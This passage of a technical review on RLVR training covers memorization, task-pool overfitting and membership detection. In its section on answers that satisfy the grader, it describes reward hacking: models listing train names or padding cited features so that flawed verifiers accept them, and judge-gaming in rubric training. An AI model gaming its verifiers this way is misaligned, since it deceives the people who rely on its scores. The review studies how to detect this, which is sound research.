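
| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78 | 50 |
| After reinforcement learning | 98 | 88 |
| After, with layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
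| After, with layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500, so these layers matter for the improvement. It's less clear that they matter because of recall. The original model solved 78% of the MATH-500 questions in this group, although Yan and colleagues had selected questions it got wrong. Many of those wrong answers must therefore have been chance failures or effects of the test conditions. The reset had an even larger effect on MinervaMath, but the model could complete almost none of those problems from memory in Wu and colleagues' test.

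Yan and colleagues also found that the reset barely affected questions the model had solved both before and after training. They take this as evidence that the layers are specific to memorization. But the original model could already solve those questions, so restoring some of its weights should do little harm anyway.

In a second intervention, Yan and colleagues changed the strength of individual neurons. On the contaminated tests, weakening selected neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy by 3.8%, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4%. These changes are small. They also chose the neurons partly because they favored the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them might raise accuracy even without memorization, although Yan and colleagues saw no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

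In their most convincing test, they trained a simple classifier to recognize signs of recall in layer 19 and weakened the related neurons only when it detected those signs. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right, and 19 of those answers became wrong again. It flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. One would expect this if some of the MATH-500 gains depended on recall, but the classifier could also have reacted to differences in style between the tests. The other 60 flagged answers stayed correct, so the intervention showed this dependence for only a minority.

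Yan and colleagues limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model showed a similar pattern, but Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of recall, and copying signals from its middle layers did not restore accuracy in the same way.

### Measuring the model before reinforcement learning

A perturbation gap in an RLVR-trained model may predate the reinforcement learning. In VAR-MATH's results for Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, for example, the gap on AMC23 was largest before RLVR. This is another reason to measure the gap both before and after training. Methods for detecting exposure during reinforcement learning also need a baseline from before RLVR, because earlier exposure can leave similar traces.

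Measuring the gain from reinforcement learning also requires a fair test of the starting checkpoint. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, greatly lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to its accuracy without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in an online critique that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least outperform its starting checkpoint when that checkpoint is given ordinary worked examples in the prompt.

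A poor prompt can distort the gap between a model's accuracy on the original tasks and on the variants, as well as the accuracy itself. Suppose a starting model solves 50% of the original tasks and 45% of the variants with a poor prompt, but 68% and 55% with a better one. Its gap is 5 points with the poor prompt and 13 with the better one. If the trained model solves 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 points, training seems to have widened the gap by 10 points when the starting model is given the poor prompt, but by only 2 when it is given the better one.

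Even with a good prompt, a growing gap doesn't prove that the model memorized tasks during reinforcement learning, because this training may have made it easier for the model to recall what it memorized in pretraining. To help distinguish the two, researchers can run the partial-prompt test on the task pool before reinforcement learning, then calculate the gap separately for tasks that the starting model cannot complete from memory.

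A control run with random rewards provides another check, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs for evaluating reinforcement-learning methods. If the gap grows as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the verifier's feedback probably didn't cause the growth. One control run is not enough, because Mao and colleagues found that runs from the same checkpoint can end more than 50 points apart.

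A checkpoint's starting accuracy doesn't predict how much it will improve with training. Two of Mao and colleagues' OLMo-2 checkpoints each started at 3.5% of problems solved, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. A difference between two trained models may therefore come from their pretraining even if they started with equal scores. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to tune a training method, and the results did not carry over to other model families. They warn against using Qwen2.5-Math alone for such research.

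## Answers that satisfy the grader without solving the task

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model what its verifier fails to check. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for this called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. The test takes an answer the model has already given and, without asking the model a second question, checks it against both the original task and a copy in which every object has a new name.

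### Rules and lists

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a collection of logic puzzles about trains that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each prompt describes the cars of several trains (their color, length and so on) and gives each train's direction. The task is to find the shortest rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. A program generates the puzzles at 20 levels of complexity and uses different rules for training and test puzzles, so memorized answers don't help.

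In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. In Prolog, the programming language that the prompt asks for, this is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

A model can also just list the trains:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The list isn't a rule, but a verifier that only checks each given train's direction will accept it. Comparing the answer with a stored rule would not work well either, because the same rule can be written in many equivalent ways.

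The copy of the task calls the trains t1 and t2 and their cars c1 and c2. The colors stay the same.

| Answer | Original task | Copy with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about red cars | Passes | Passes, because t1 has a red car and t2 doesn't |
| List of trains | Passes | Fails, because t1 and t2 aren't on the list |

Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. Unlike an ordinary variant, the copy can't be harder for the model, because the model never has to solve it. Chance differences between attempts can't affect the result either, because both checks use the same answer.

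### Where the shortcuts appeared

The table shows results for nine models or settings. Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once. "Real rules" are answers that pass the renamed check. The last column counts both real rules and shortcuts, which gives the score under the original verifier.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Real rules, levels 16–20 (%) | Original verifier, levels 16–20 (%) |
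|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 331 | 3 | 77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5-nano found a real rule only 3% of the time, but the original verifier would have scored it at 77%, well above GPT-5.

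Across all models, Helff and colleagues report 40 shortcuts at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-nano produced almost three-quarters of them, but the other models also took more shortcuts at the higher levels (128) than at the lower ones (4). Some of the reported totals differ by one from the detailed results.

They also report that GPT-5-mini's shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as its reasoning effort went from low to medium to high, and suggest that models may use the extra computation to find and exploit shortcuts. But GPT-5-mini also found many more real rules at higher effort, and the trend doesn't hold for every model. In AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a longer list of results from the same research group, GPT-5-nano's shortcuts rose from 70 to 368 and then fell to 325 across the same three settings. Shortcuts by GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI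 model, rose from 4 to 57 and then fell to 11.

Some shortcuts were plain lists of eastbound trains. GPT-5 once wrote its list as a rule under which a train goes east if it contains any of several named cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. Helff and colleagues find this version particularly worrying because it suggests pressure to hide the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that SLR-Bench prompts ask for an answer of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", and GPT-5 fit its list into that form.

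### Did reinforcement learning cause them?

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, which they class as RLVR-trained. They found none in the models they class as not RLVR-trained, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral 3. They conclude that the shortcuts are specific to RLVR-trained models.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. OpenAI has not published the training details of its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones used RLVR. They also label Ministral 3 a reasoning model without RLVR, but *Ministral 3* (2026), the developer's report, describes a GRPO stage for the reasoning versions, with questions from mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. If Helff and colleagues tested those versions, Ministral 3 was trained with RLVR and showed no shortcuts. The 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 showed no shortcuts either.

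The longer leaderboard covers 56 models or settings. Thirty of them have no shortcuts, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5. OpenAI's models account for 97% of the shortcuts. The way OpenAI trained some of its models probably explains the shortcuts better than RLVR in general does, but outsiders can't check which part of that training was responsible.

Olmo's developers publish their training methods, which show that Olmo 3.1 32B had a longer RLVR stage than Olmo 3 32B. Olmo 3.1 32B produced 13 shortcuts, while the earlier model produced none. Longer training may have caused this, but 13 answers out of 1,000 from one pair of models is not much evidence.

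The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the original check and the other using the renamed check. They kept everything else the same and tracked scores on both checks in both runs.

In the run with the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The flaw in the verifier very probably caused the difference, although with one run per verifier it's unclear how much the size and timing of the gap would vary.

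GRPO ignores groups in which every attempt succeeds, which may explain why shortcuts would appear mainly on hard puzzles. If no attempt at a hard puzzle finds the rule but two list the trains, only those two get positive credit. Listing satisfies the grader on every puzzle, so each hard puzzle reinforces the same habit.

A model can't develop a habit from random verifier errors in this way. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work in which randomly flipping up to 40% of the labels did little harm to RLVR. The paper focuses on systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger.

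### Asking again and checking again

An ordinary variant test would miss this habit. Given a new puzzle with different trains, the model lists the new trains and the same verifier accepts the list, so the perturbation gap is zero. LiMem, which counts puzzles that the model solves only in their original form, would also be zero. Listing earns reward on new tasks just as a real skill would. Asking the model again can't expose the habit as long as the verifier stays the same, but checking the same answer in a different way can.

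Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, show this in a second domain. Their models had to explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action by citing the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible feature combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each case. The flawed verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones.

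After 150 training steps, the model cited far more features than it needed, in one case eight when three were enough. On rule sets it had never trained on, its average score from the flawed verifier was 0.940. Its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, whereas a model trained on the exact score instead reached 0.871. Testing the first model on new tasks with the flawed verifier would have made its generalization appear excellent. In replications with other models and settings, training with the flawed verifier led to a lower exact score in all ten cases, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven.

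Asking again is more useful when the verifier is wrong about a single task, as with the slightly wrong stored answer to the sail problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested such errors on a larger scale by replacing some stored answers with the model's most common wrong answer to each problem. A Llama model's reward on MATH rose at almost the same rate regardless of how many answers were wrong, so it was evidently learning the wrong ones too. Training could reinforce these answers because the model already produced them sometimes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such wrong answers "active". A problem with changed numbers and a correct stored answer should expose this memorization.

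The table compares what the two kinds of test can reveal.

| What the model has learned | New variant, same verifier | Same answer, better check |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to one task | Reveals it if the variant has a different answer | Can't reveal it, because the answer is right |
| A wrong stored answer to one task | Reveals it if the variant's stored answer is right | Reveals it |
| A wrong program that one task's tests accept | May reveal it if the variant's tests are stricter | Reveals it if the new tests cover the mistake |
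| A trick that works on every task | Can't reveal it | Reveals it if the new check covers the trick |

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a better check has to add information from outside the training run. Two situations can have the same verifier and the same rewards, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some accepted answers are wrong in the other. The model learns the same things in both and the training records look the same, so no monitor that uses only those records can tell the two situations apart. Collecting more records from the same verifier doesn't help.

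The proof assumes that the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. But a person who knows that the task asked for a rule can also tell that a list of train names doesn't answer it. The check with renamed trains adds the information that the names shouldn't matter.

### What a second check can miss

Renaming exposes only answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by its features, answering, for example, that a train goes east if it has a short red car with a railing, or a long blue car with full walls, and so on for every eastbound train. This answer would be no more general than a list of names, but it would pass both checks. New trains that follow the true rule would expose it. The near-zero gap in the second Olmo run therefore rules out lists of names, but some of that model's rules may still have been lists of descriptions.

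The second check can also be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models on 250 simple Python tasks, rewarding programs that passed about three tests per task. Zhang then ran the programs on about 105 additional tests per task. For the model studied most closely, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests. Zhang found that only 48% of these 2,821 failing programs were definitely wrong. Some of the others failed because an additional test was faulty or used an input that the task didn't allow.

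The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed during 400 steps of training, and the models had written the same kinds of wrong programs before training. A gap between two checks therefore doesn't prove that training taught the model a shortcut. Researchers also need to measure this gap before training, as they do with the perturbation gap. Copies of the same model trained on the additional tests scored only 0.2 points higher on new tasks.

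Weak tests did much less harm here than the flawed verifier in the Olmo experiment. One likely reason is that the tests for each Python task accepted different wrong programs, so training had no single trick to reinforce. But Zhang's models were small and the runs were short, so the gap might still grow with larger models or longer runs.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used AI judges to score answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, and a stronger panel of judges to check the same answers. In medical runs with a weak judge, the panel at first disagreed with about 39% of the newly awarded credit, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The panel makes mistakes too, but performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also fell late in the run with the weak judge.

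Researchers can look for flaws in the verifier before they train a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding verifiers wrong answers to see which ones they accept. For example, a code checker might treat printed text as proof that a program works. Zhang similarly ran both sets of tests on programs from the untrained model. The results predicted quite well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

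Helff and colleagues tested their method only on train puzzles and leave open whether the same shortcuts appear in mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. The puzzles suit the method unusually well because the answer is a rule that a program can apply to renamed trains. Answers that are themselves programs can be checked in a similar way, by running them on new inputs. Where such a check exists, developers can run it on every rollout during training and treat a growing gap as a warning. But if the answer is only a number, such as 43, it can't be applied to another case, so finding out how the model got it requires reading its reasoning or asking a new question.

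## Repeating a fixed task pool: training and validation curves

Every reinforcement-learning run records how often the verifier accepts the model's rollouts. Developers usually also test checkpoints on validation tasks, which the run doesn't train on. If success on the task pool keeps rising while success on the validation tasks stalls, the later improvement isn't carrying over to the validation tasks. Comparing the two curves is the easiest way to look for pool overfitting, since it needs no variants. Results differ across studies on how many passes through a pool happen before the curves separate, and the separation has several possible causes.

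### Twenty passes through 7,500 problems

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the roughly 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each step used 1,024 problems, so an epoch took about seven steps and the run took 140. For the first five epochs, success on the training problems and accuracy on MATH-500 rose together. After that, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed near 72%.

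Training success was therefore about three points below validation accuracy at epoch 5 and about five points above it at the end. This change of about eight points is more informative than the gap at any one time, which means little because the two sets of problems can differ in difficulty and the model could write longer answers in the evaluation than in training.

Over the run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Most of the later training was on problems the model had nearly mastered.

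MATH-500 is a doubtful validation set for this model because Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete many of its problems from memory. MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, two harder collections, are more informative. The table shows average results on the two, in percent. The second run used a training rule that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
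|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| Standard run, epoch 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| Standard run, epoch 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |
| Second run, epoch 5 | 36.2 | 78.4 |
| Second run, epoch 20 | 38.7 | 75.8 |

In the standard run, the last 15 epochs added only 0.4 points to pass@1 and took 4.6 points off pass@256. Chen and colleagues conclude that current training schedules are too long. But in the second run, the same 15 epochs added 2.5 points to both pass@1 and MATH-500 accuracy, so training does not always plateau after five epochs, even with this model and pool. Small differences are uncertain because each method was run only once. Two sets of results for the second method after 20 epochs differ by one point on MATH-500.

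### Why one success in eight is enough for pass@256

One success in eight rollouts suggests that the model's success rate on the problem, p, is about 1/8. The formula for pass@k then gives

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 − 0.0000000000000014

By this measure, the problem is already solved. Raising p slightly increases pass@256 at a rate of 256 × (1 − p)²⁵⁵, which is 256 when p is 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Further training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256.

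Repeated training on a fixed task pool can lower pass@256 on other problems, because each update also makes the model favor its usual way of answering. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 31%, and its pass@256 is above 99% on both. If more training moves the two rates to 63% and 0%, average pass@1 rises to 31.5%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

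One success in eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of p. A problem with a true success rate of 1% produces at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. Chen and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty by treating all values of p as equally likely before the attempts. The expected slope is then 8.73 after no successes, 0.27 after one and below 0.01 after two or more. The difference in expected slope between zero successes and one would be smaller in a pool with many nearly impossible problems, where a single success is more often luck.

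Zero successes in eight attempts is also ambiguous. A model with a 5% success rate per attempt fails all eight 66% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256.

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues trained models only on problems with a particular number of successes. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above its starting value on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. GRPO would provide no learning signal from a group of eight failures, but the rule in this experiment makes each failed answer less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't sampled.

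They also followed the problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems went from solvable to unsolvable. A single new success is weak evidence of learning. If training had not changed the model, a lone success among the 512 attempts (256 before training and 256 after) would come after training 50% of the time. It takes five successes for the probability that all of them come after training to fall below 5%.

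A falling pass@256 therefore shows that the model has lost some rare successes, but not that it has memorized the answers to its training problems. Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses, since 256 attempts give the model many chances to guess correctly.

### Repeated problems compared with new ones

The 20-epoch run has no matching run on fresh problems, so repetition may have contributed little to the plateau. The model might have stalled after the same amount of training on new problems, especially because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell during the run.

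Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made the comparison directly. They held the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of times each problem appeared:

number of different problems × reuse factor = total problems shown

With a total of 50,000 problem presentations, for example, a reuse factor of 1 means 50,000 different problems, a factor of 25 means 2,000 problems shown 25 times each, and a factor of 100 means 500 problems. The researchers drew a separate random subset for each run and measured accuracy on 500 held-out problems from the same source.

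Final accuracy did not decline significantly at reuse factors up to 25, but the model clearly overfit at 100, so the damage begins somewhere between the two. Tan and colleagues conclude that the total amount of training matters more than the number of different problems.

This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results more than it seems to, because single-attempt accuracy didn't fall in their run either, even with a reuse factor of 20. The decline was in pass@256, which Tan and colleagues' accuracy measure doesn't capture. A small decline in accuracy might also have gone unnoticed, because repeated runs of the seven-billion-parameter model typically differed by about 1.5 points.

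The order of the problems complicates the comparison. Tan and colleagues sorted each subset from easy to hard and kept that order on every pass. A run without repetition therefore moved from easy to hard once, while a run with a reuse factor of 25 returned to the easy problems 24 times. Restarting from easy problems might have helped or hurt the repeated runs, apart from any effect of repetition itself.

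### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem by filling each batch with 128 copies of it. The model attempted each copy eight times, making 1,024 attempts per step. When it trained on the sail problem, its average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, after training accuracy had levelled off. When it trained on a geometry problem instead, average accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

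The model's reasoning on its training problem turned into gibberish only after about 1,400 steps for the sail problem and 1,800 for the geometry problem, when it had made well over a million attempts. Neither accuracy curve showed this, so only someone reading the model's answers to the training problem would have noticed.

A model trained on one problem can keep learning even when it nearly always gets that problem right. Under GRPO, a group of eight right answers has no effect, but at 99% accuracy, about 10 of the 128 groups in each step still contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues' training rule also includes a term that encourages varied output. Without this term, test accuracy improved little after step 150. Including it raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly added another 0.8. The late improvement seems to have depended on keeping the model from settling on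 one response.

The model's best score on MATH500 also depended on the stored answer to the sail problem: it was 74.8% with the original answer, 57.0% with 4, and 64.4% with 929725, which the model never learned to give. Memorizing 4, a badly wrong answer, thus led to a lower score on other problems than earning no reward at all, though all three scores were far above the starting 36.0%.

One problem may not always be enough. A model may not need many different problems to improve its formatting and bring out skills it already has. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning, benefited more from variety. Its OlympiadBench score rose by 9.1 points with one training problem, 12.2 with sixteen and 16.3 with 1,209.

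The pool of 1,209 problems also produced different curves from the single problem. When Wang and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the pool, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy didn't improve significantly after step 1,000. At 128 problems per step, the model had made about 106 passes through the pool by step 1,000, close to the reuse factor at which Tan and colleagues saw overfitting.

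However, the improvement may have stopped for a reason other than repetition. The same model reached its best MATH500 score at step 1,160 both with this pool and with the 7,500 MATH training problems. That is about 123 passes through the small pool but only 20 through the large one. If repetition had been the limit, the score should have peaked much earlier with the small pool. Which checkpoint scores best is partly luck, but the match suggests that the number of updates can matter more than the number of passes.

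### What the extra training reward consists of

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tried to remove the part of training that raises reward without helping on new tasks. A language model's weights are stored in large matrices. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits the change in each matrix, ΔW, into a sum of simple terms ordered by size:

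ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and σ is the size of the term. Every ten steps, Ye and colleagues kept only the first term and continued training from there. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K.

In both cases, training reward was clearly lower than in an ordinary run, but test accuracy was almost as high. The researchers call this "implicit reward overfitting". They believe the discarded terms mainly help the model earn reward on its training tasks.

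This interpretation depends on how often the model had seen those tasks. A run normally scores each batch before learning from it, so the training reward during the first pass comes from problems that are new to the model. The GSM8K run used two questions per batch and would need about 3,700 batches for one pass. Before that point, stored answers can't cause a difference in reward, but differences between training and testing might, such as how randomly the model samples its answers.

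The discarded terms also contributed to test performance. Ye and colleagues took another RLVR-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, and kept only the first term of its total change. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 78.2% to 74.6%, and its score on a safety test fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The experiment shows that training reward and test accuracy can diverge, but it doesn't show that memorization explains the difference.

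A mathematical result limits how much memorization could explain. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on new tasks ≥ accuracy on training tasks − (1 + √(1/n)) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

Here m is the number of different training tasks, n is the number of attempts per task used to measure accuracy, and C is the compressed size, in bits, of the change to the model. The new tasks must come from the same source as the training tasks.

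A small change can't store many answers. If the change compresses to 5,000 bits and the pool has 456,285 problems, the size of Zhu and colleagues' mathematics pool, there is one bit for every 91 problems. With 64 attempts per problem and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts about 7 points from training accuracy. For the same change and a pool of 7,500 problems, it would subtract 54 points, and the guarantee would be almost worthless. The number of passes doesn't appear in the formula, so repeating the problems can't make up for a small pool.

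An ordinary RLVR update is far too large to give a useful guarantee of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-4B with RLVR, then transferred its skills to a second copy that could change only in very limited ways. This copy kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy. In four subjects, the copy's guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the untrained model's accuracy and 6% to 11% below the copy's measured accuracy.

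So a substantial part of what the models learned from RLVR in these runs was general skill. The first model may still have memorized some tasks, because the guarantee covers only the compressed copy. The pools also contained about 440,000 to 2.5 million tasks, so the result is weak evidence against memorization when a small pool is repeated many times.

### Memorization while test accuracy rises

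Memorization can happen in a few passes and without a gap between the training and validation curves. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment, test accuracy rose while the models were memorizing their own false statements. The average gain over two epochs was 8.93% on questions about stories and articles and 3.22% on general trivia, so a developer watching only the validation curve would have thought the run was successful.

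The probability that a model would generate a false statement rose sharply just after the update that rewarded the statement, and stayed high. A second epoch generally didn't erase the effect. When the multiple-choice test included "none of the above", the models chose that option 7.23 percentage points less often after the false statement was rewarded. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the memorization score by only about half a point.

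How GRPO computes advantages probably explains why the effect was strongest for hard questions. A correct attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one of eight, but +0.38 if seven are correct. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success, including any false statements in it, about seven times as strongly as a common one.

Recognizing a false statement among four options is easier than producing it unprompted, so these figures don't measure how often the models would repeat the errors in ordinary use.

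### Why the studies differ

The table compares the runs with known amounts of repetition.

| Study | Different tasks | Repetition | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 7B model | 7,500 | 20 passes | Accuracy flat after 5 passes in one run, rising slowly in another |
| Tan and colleagues | Varied | Up to 25 passes | No significant loss compared with new problems |
| Tan and colleagues | Varied | 100 passes | Clear overfitting |
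| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B model | 7,500 | About 20 passes | Best MATH500 score |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B model | 1,209 | About 212 passes | No significant improvement after 106 passes |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B model | 1 | About 2 million attempts | Accuracy rose long after training accuracy levelled off |
| Atmakuru and Goyal | 3,609 | 1 to 2 passes | Accuracy rose, and models memorized false statements |

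The number of passes alone doesn't predict the outcome. On the same 7,500 problems, the 7B model levelled off after about five passes in the standard run, while the 1.5B model performed best after about 20. The number of updates doesn't explain the difference either, because the 1.5B model had received about 33 times as many by its best point as the 7B model had when it levelled off.

Difficulty may explain part of it. The 7B model started with 64.5% on MATH-500 and soon solved most of its training problems reliably, so it had little left to learn from the pool. The 1.5B model started at 36.0% and had more to gain. Tan and colleagues' problems were harder still. Their 7B model reached only about 34% on held-out problems after training, so it could still learn from later passes. Harder pools carry a different risk. Successes are rarer, so GRPO reinforces each one more strongly, even when the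 reasoning was unsound and the answer was lucky.

The type of task also matters. Mathematics problems share methods, so training on one can help with another, and even a single problem can bring out habits useful elsewhere. Isolated facts share very little, so a model that learns one is memorizing it even on the first pass.

### What a growing gap can mean

Suppose a model's accuracy on its training problems rises from 70% to 85% while its accuracy on new problems stays at 70%. It may have stored some of the answers. It may also have learned which method each training problem needs, or how to avoid a particular mistake, in which case it might still solve those problems with different numbers. Both count as pool overfitting.

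The model may also be learning and forgetting at the same time. In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems. Training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy and pass@32 on AIME 2024 stagnated or fell from about step 140. When they compared pairs of checkpoints, they found that the later one solved some validation problems that the earlier one couldn't, but failed on others that the earlier one had solved. These newly failed problems often made up more than 10% of the validation problems, and 35% in the worst case.

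In such a run, training can maintain the skills that the pool requires while other skills fade. The curves would then separate even if the model had stored no answers. But some of the apparent forgetting is probably due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 32 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all of its next 32. The training and validation problems also came from different sources, so the model may have improved at the kind of problem in its pool without improving at AIME problems.

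Training and validation curves that stay close together don't prove general skill either. If the same flawed verifier scores both sets, a trick such as listing the trains raises both curves. If validation problems leaked into pretraining, the model can also raise the validation curve by recalling them.

Renumbered versions of the training problems would help distinguish these cases. In the example above, a model that solves 84% of the renumbered problems has learned something about the training problems that still applies when the numbers change. If it solves only 71%, and the new numbers don't make the problems harder, it probably relies on memorized answers. Logic-RL reported low memorization scores on a test of this kind, but after far fewer passes than the 100 at which Tan and colleagues saw clear overfitting.

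## Rollout diversity and entropy as signs of training exposure

Comparing training and validation curves requires knowing which tasks were in the training pool. Outsiders often have only the finished model, and many developers don't publish their training tasks. Membership detection tries to infer from the model's behavior which tasks it trained on. After RLVR, models tend to answer tasks from their pool (seen tasks) in fewer different ways than new ones (unseen tasks). Low diversity is therefore a useful sign of training exposure, though a weak one for any single task. It also doesn't establish memorization, since a model can train on a task without memorizing it.

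### Why likelihood tests stop working

Supervised training raises the probability that a model assigns to every token in its training texts. A detector can therefore flag texts to which the model assigns unusually high probability. The simplest version uses perplexity or its logarithm, the loss. A popular alternative, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, because a text that is new to the model usually contains a few tokens with very low probability.

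RLVR doesn't give the model a solution text to imitate, so nothing in training favors the published solution over any other correct one. Training does make the rewarded rollouts more probable, but an outsider doesn't have them. Measuring the probability of new answers sampled from the model doesn't help much either, because a model assigns fairly high probability to its own answers whether or not it trained on the task.

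In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised learning and GRPO on the same problems, with the amount of exposure matched. They put 64 problems from MATH-500 into a pool of 640, held out another 64, and trained Qwen2-7B with one method or the other. The model could solve each of these problems sometimes but not always, so GRPO had something to learn from. The table shows the AUC of the two likelihood tests, applied to the reference solutions.

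| Model | Loss | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Supervised, one epoch | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Supervised, two epochs | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, exposure of one epoch | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR, exposure of two epochs | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Over the RLVR run, loss on the reference solutions rose by 0.56, making them less probable under the model. The increase was the same for seen and unseen problems, so the tests had no difference in loss to detect.

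The model's accuracy did differ between seen and unseen problems, rising from 14.1% to 17.0% on the seen ones and falling from 13.2% to 8.8% on the unseen ones. The final gap of 8.2 points has a 95% range of 0.8 to 15.9, so its size is very uncertain. The drop on unseen problems contributed more to the gap than the rise on seen ones.

Dai and colleagues also looked for traces of exposure inside the model. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict the next token of the reference solution from the model's internal signals, which measures how much information about the solution the layer contains. They then measured how well the model's own output stage predicts the same token from the same signals. In the deep layers, supervised training shifted the loss in favor of seen problems by 0.042 for the classifier and 0.182 for the output stage. After RLVR, the shifts were only 0.002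 and 0.028. These measurements cover only the reference solutions, so they don't rule out that the model stored solutions it generated itself.

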